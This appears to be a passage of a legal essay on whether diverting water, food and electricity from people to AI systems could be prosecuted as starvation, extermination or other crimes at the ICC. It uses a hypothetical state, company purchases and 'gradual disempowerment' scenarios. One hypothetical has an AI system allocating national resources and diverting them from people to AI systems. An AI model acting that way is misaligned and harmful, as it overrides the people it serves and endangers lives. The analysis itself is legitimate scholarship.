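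Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries already exist, a simple utilitarian should give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They do not recommend acting on this conclusion. They want an outcome that includes "a greatly flourishing human population", and prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian loses almost nothing by accepting that split. They think ordinary people might find it more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth.

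That recommendation does not justify a government taking water from people today. Leaving people with 0.01% of today's economy would kill nearly everyone. That share would equal everything people now have only if the economy were 10,000 times its present size.

One objection to the argument itself, which Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge, is that many moral theories forbid taking people's possessions merely because someone else would gain more from them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* adds that they seem to confuse two claims. They define a super-beneficiary as a single being that benefits unusually well, but the first path they describe is rapid copying, which produces more minds without making any of them benefit more. This distinction matters a great deal to someone who compares claims one at a time rather than only adding up welfare, because a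 starving person has a stronger claim to food than any one digital mind has to another pleasant hour. Nobody has shown that any existing AI system has welfare, whereas the harm to hungry people is certain.

Treating people and digital minds equally could leave people without enough to live on, even without utilitarianism. Suppose a state divides $100 billion a year equally among 10 million people, who get $10,000 each. If 990 million digital minds gain the same right, each share falls to $100 a year, which might keep a digital mind running but would not feed a person. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that limits on copying digital minds could be fair, since societies would probably also restrict human reproduction if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

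### Losing resources without a plan

People could lose access to food and water even if nobody accepted the welfare argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human needs largely because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, businesses and officials will have less reason to keep people fed. In the extreme case, which the paper calls "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop producing some of the goods they need to survive. Sen's weavers starved in much the same way when prices rose.

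Several steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the future are uncertain. People might keep an income from investments or government payments, and would then lose influence but not their food. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues' most important claim for criminal law is that the diversion of resources requires no deliberate scheme, because a prosecutor has to find a person who intended the harm or knew it would happen.

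Computing still uses a small share of the world's resources. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres, which do much besides AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5% of world demand, and could use about 950 terawatt-hours, or about 3%, in 2030. Demand from AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025, according to the trade publication Enlit. In 2025 the agency estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, roughly one part in 7,000 of the fresh water that people withdraw. Some towns have serious disputes over water and electricity bills, but data centres are not depriving any population of what it needs to survive. Companies build them to serve customers rather than for the welfare of AI systems.

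### A hypothetical state of ten million people

The government of a hypothetical ICC member country diverts water, farmland and electricity to computing over ten years. Its ministers sincerely believe that the AI systems gain more welfare than people lose. In their planning paper, they predict that food prices will rise and meals will shrink, but that imports will prevent anything worse. The country is at peace, its borders are open and every region bears part of the loss. Harvests shrink, water pumps run for fewer hours and rural clinics cannot keep medicines cold. The annual death rate rises from 8 to 11 per 1,000 people and stays there for the decade.

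In a population of 10 million, that is 30,000 extra deaths a year, or about 0.08 per 10,000 people a day. Adding ordinary deaths brings the total to about 0.3, far below both the famine threshold of 2 and the range of 1 to 2 that USAID (2023) gives for Phase 4, the emergency phase. But over ten years the extra deaths add up to 300,000, more than the nearly 260,000 in Somalia's famine of 2010 to 2012.

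There would be enough deaths for extermination, and Case Matrix Network notes that prosecutors need not identify the victims by name. It would be harder to prove that the diversion caused any individual death. The country's annual deaths have risen from 80,000 to 110,000, so only about 27% of current deaths are extra, and a death picked at random would probably have happened anyway. A prosecutor would do better to start with the clinic records of malnourished children in the worst-hit villages.

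The table applies each crime to these facts. The last row assumes that a national court applies the ABILA Study Group's draft.

| Crime | Likely result | Main obstacle | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation (war crime) | No | There is no armed conflict | Treaty text |
| Genocide | No | Ministers do not aim to destroy a protected group | Treaty text and case law |
| Persecution | No | Ministers did not choose victims by identity | Treaty text; inference |
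| Extermination and murder | No | Ministers expected smaller meals, not deaths | ICC case law on intent |
| Other inhumane acts | Probably not | There is no clear policy of attacking civilians | Inference |
| Draft crime of starvation | Probably not | Same, and ministers expected imports to prevent malnutrition | Inference |

Charging the ministers with persecuting humans for being human, because they favour AI systems, would stretch the crime of persecution too far. Species is not among the listed grounds, and the ministers have not singled out one group of people from the rest. A genocide charge would face a similar difficulty. Even a government that wanted its people gone to free up resources would arguably not be destroying a national group "as such", because nationality would not be the reason. Prosecutors in Cambodia charged genocide over the Cham and Vietnamese minorities, but not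 over the much larger number of Khmer who died.

### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the case make a large difference. "Existing crimes" in the table means those the ICC can try.

| What changes | Existing crimes | With the draft crime of starvation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials are warned of mass deaths and continue | Intent to kill is likely, but an attack on civilians is doubtful | Arguable | Case law on intent; inference on the attack |
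| The government blocks relief and emigration | Other inhumane acts likely; murder and extermination too if officials knew people would die | Likely, without proof of a death | Preliminary ICC rulings; inference |
| One ethnic region bears the loss | Persecution if officials chose it for its ethnicity; genocide unlikely | Easier to prove persecution, because starvation can be the linked crime | Case law on genocide; inference on the rest |
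| The country is at war | Starvation only if the diversion is a way of fighting | Little change | Treaty text; inference |
| Companies buy the resources | Probably none | Probably none | Inference |
| An AI system makes the decision | Depends on what officials knew | Same, but prosecutors need to prove less | Treaty text; inference |

In the third year, the chief statistician reports 90,000 extra deaths so far and predicts 30,000 more each year. The ministers read the report and renew the programme. From then on, they are virtually certain that people will die, which is enough for intent under the ICC Appeals Chamber's reading of Article 30. The slow pace helps the prosecutor because the ministers have to renew the programme each year, and the figures become more reliable over time.

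The ministers' justification also counts against them, because a cabinet paper that weighs 30,000 human deaths against the welfare of AI systems shows that they expected those deaths. A planner who exports grain to build factories, by contrast, can claim to have expected everyone to eat better in the end. If judges followed the Cambodian tribunal, the ministers might escape an extermination charge because they did not desire the deaths, but they could still face a murder charge.

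The prosecutor would still have to prove an attack on civilians. The ministers want water and electricity, and a court that construes crimes strictly could well decide that they have no policy against the people who lose them. The draft would narrow this gap, because proving a policy of taking away people's water when officials expect acute malnutrition might be enough. The renewal order would be good evidence of that. The defence could still argue that the policy was not directed against civilians.

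Turning back a grain ship does not free any water for computers, and a ban on emigration works against the plan because people who leave stop using the country's water and electricity. The welfare argument therefore cannot explain these measures, and a prosecutor could infer that the government wanted to hide the deaths or keep control of the population. Soviet travel bans supported a similar inference about the famine of 1932–33.

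The closest judicial support is the ICC's preliminary decision on the Gaza warrants, which concerned a war. The ABILA Study Group cites non-judicial support from UN inquiries that treated starvation in North Korea, Myanmar and Ethiopia as a possible "other inhumane act", and from a 1949 memorandum in which UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie raised the same possibility. Under the draft, a government that stops food at the border would probably be acting "in a way calculated to deny" people the food's sustenance value.

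If all 30,000 deaths a year fall on an ethnic minority region of one million people, its death rate rises to about 1.04 per 10,000 people a day, just inside the range for Phase 4. The diversion could kill more than a quarter of the region's people within ten years.

This would still probably not be genocide. Even in the case over the Rohingya, the International Court of Justice rejected the claim about destructive living conditions. In the hypothetical region, judges could also plausibly attribute the deprivation to the demand for computing. That explanation would be weaker if officials had rejected a cheaper river elsewhere and discussed how soon the minority would disappear. Without such evidence that officials aimed to destroy the group, choosing the region for its ethnicity would point to persecution. It would also help prove an attack on civilians, because it shows that officials had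 these people in mind.

In a war, the prosecutor could charge starvation without proving an attack on civilians, but only if the diversion is a method of warfare. If the computers guide drones and choose targets, the government is taking water from civilians to supply its army, which might qualify on the broad reading of the crime. If the computers serve only the welfare of the AI systems, the diversion is not a method of warfare.

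The law applies differently if the government occupies a neighbour's province and pipes its river to data centres at home. The Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) also makes it a war crime to wilfully cause great suffering to people protected by the Geneva Conventions, who include most inhabitants of occupied territory. This charge does not require a method of warfare or a policy of attacking civilians. For officials who knew that the province would go hungry, it would probably fit better than the starvation charge, although no court has applied it to a diversion of this kind.

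Suppose that 20 competing companies each buy 3% of the country's water at the market price. Together they take 60%, and people go hungry, but no single purchase would have caused a shortage. The companies have no common purpose, so a prosecutor cannot treat them as one criminal group. The draft doesn't help much, because nobody would expect any one purchase to cause acute malnutrition.

If one company buys the whole 60% and its directors have read the forecasts, the case against them is stronger. They could still argue that buying water from willing sellers does not deprive anyone of it, and that they have no policy towards the people who can no longer afford it. The government could ban the purchases, but failing to do so is an omission, which can count as a policy of attack only in exceptional circumstances. Criminal law is therefore weakest in the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe,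 where many separate, legal decisions leave people without food.

### Who answers for an AI system's decision

Suppose a government lets an AI system allocate the country's water and electricity, and the system diverts them from people to AI systems. The ICC cannot try the system, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits the court to "natural persons", meaning human beings. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also rejects criminal responsibility for AI agents, partly because assigning them intent is difficult. By contrast, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that holding an AI system accountable, or an associated entity such as its owner, would be useful because an autonomous system may have no human operator. National law could make AI systems accountable, but the ICC could not try one unless the Rome Statute were amended.

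Usually, though, prosecutors can charge people. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that current law, mainly in the United States, treats an AI system as property and a "mere instrument". A minister who approves a system's plan after reading that it will kill people has used an instrument, much as a poisoner uses poison. Human workers may also carry out the plan by closing valves and cutting power lines. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime "through another person", even if that person is innocent. ICC judges convicted Dominic Ongwen partly on this basis, for attacks by fighters under his command.

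The results below are inferences from Articles 25, 30 and 33. They assume that the prosecutor has proved an attack on civilians and that the people in the table knew of it, except where those people lacked the information.

| Person | What the person knew | Likely result at the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Minister who approves the plan | Read the system's forecast of 30,000 deaths a year | Guilty, as if the minister had written the plan |
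| Minister who approves the plan | Never asked for a forecast | Not guilty, unless judges treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge |
| Minister who renews the system's authority in year three | Has seen the death figures | Guilty over later deaths |
| Developer who sold the software | Knew only that a ministry would use it for planning | Not guilty, because aiding a crime requires the purpose of facilitating it |
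| Engineer who closes the valves on a minister's order | Knows that villagers will die | Probably guilty, because orders do not excuse crimes against humanity |

The hardest case is the minister who never asks for a forecast, because Article 30 requires that the minister knew people would starve. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that people who choose to activate a system keep control of it, even if they cannot predict what it will do. On this view, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can be to blame when it kills the wrong person. That is a reasonable account of moral blame, but choosing to activate a system does not prove the knowledge that Article 30 requires.

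Superior responsibility does not solve this problem, because Article 28 requires subordinates who commit crimes, and software cannot form criminal intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that command responsibility widens the accountability gap for autonomous military systems. The state remains responsible for what its organs do, whether a person or software carries out the act, so another government might be able to sue over the diversion even if no official could be convicted.

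*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Governments have made no equivalent commitment for ministries that distribute water.

New national offences could close part of the gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for users of AI agents when the risks are common knowledge. This would cover the careless minister, but strict liability is better suited to offences punished by fines than to crimes against humanity, which can carry a life sentence. The draft crime of starvation might also apply to this minister, but only if judges ask what a careful official would have expected.

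### Whether an AI system can be "another person"

The ministers could also claim they were rescuing the AI systems, which would stop running without electricity. Article 31 excuses some acts that protect "another person" from unlawful force or from imminent death or serious bodily harm.

No international court has decided whether an AI system can be "another person", so the answer has to come from the text. Article 31 describes when "a person" is not criminally responsible. That person must be human, because the International Criminal Court tries only humans, so "another person" most naturally means another human. *Operational Agency* cites an American ruling that animals could not sue because they were not "persons" under the relevant statutes, but that ruling concerned particular American laws and would have little influence at the International Criminal Court.

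Defence lawyers could reply that judges must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, but Article 22 applies that rule to the definition of a crime, not to defences. They could also cite Article 21, which forbids judges to interpret the law with adverse distinctions based on "birth or other status". This rule resembles a principle Shulman and Bostrom endorse, that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of. But Article 21 refers to internationally recognised human rights, so it is a weak basis for extending protection to machines.

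Recognizing AI systems as legal persons in national law would not settle the matter either. Companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River are legal persons, but a company's bankruptcy is not a death, and a river cannot suffer bodily harm in the ordinary sense. It is also unclear whether shutting down an AI system is like killing it if someone can restart it or run an exact copy.

Without governments' agreement, judges are unlikely to accept the consequences of a wider meaning of "person". The Elements of Crimes for murder and extermination refer to killing "one or more persons". If AI systems were also persons in that sense, a government that shut down a million of them to restore water to starving villages could face a charge of extermination.

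Even if judges accepted that AI systems are persons, the ten-year diversion would not qualify as a rescue. Villagers who drink from their own river are not using force against anyone. The diversion mostly improves the AI systems' welfare rather than protecting them from imminent death, and the government could have built fewer of them.

Whether the law counts digital minds as persons could matter in a sudden emergency. Suppose a storm leaves enough power for either a clinic with 40 dialysis patients or a building housing a million digital minds with no backups. The operator saves the digital minds, and the patients die. This is not an attack on civilians, so a national court would have to hear the case. If the law treats the digital minds as persons, the operator can at least argue necessity, although courts have usually refused to weigh numbers of lives. That argument almost certainly fails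 if the law treats them as property.

The draft treaty on crimes against humanity leaves most defences to national law. The same minister could therefore have an arguable defence in a country that recognised AI systems as persons and none in a country that did not.
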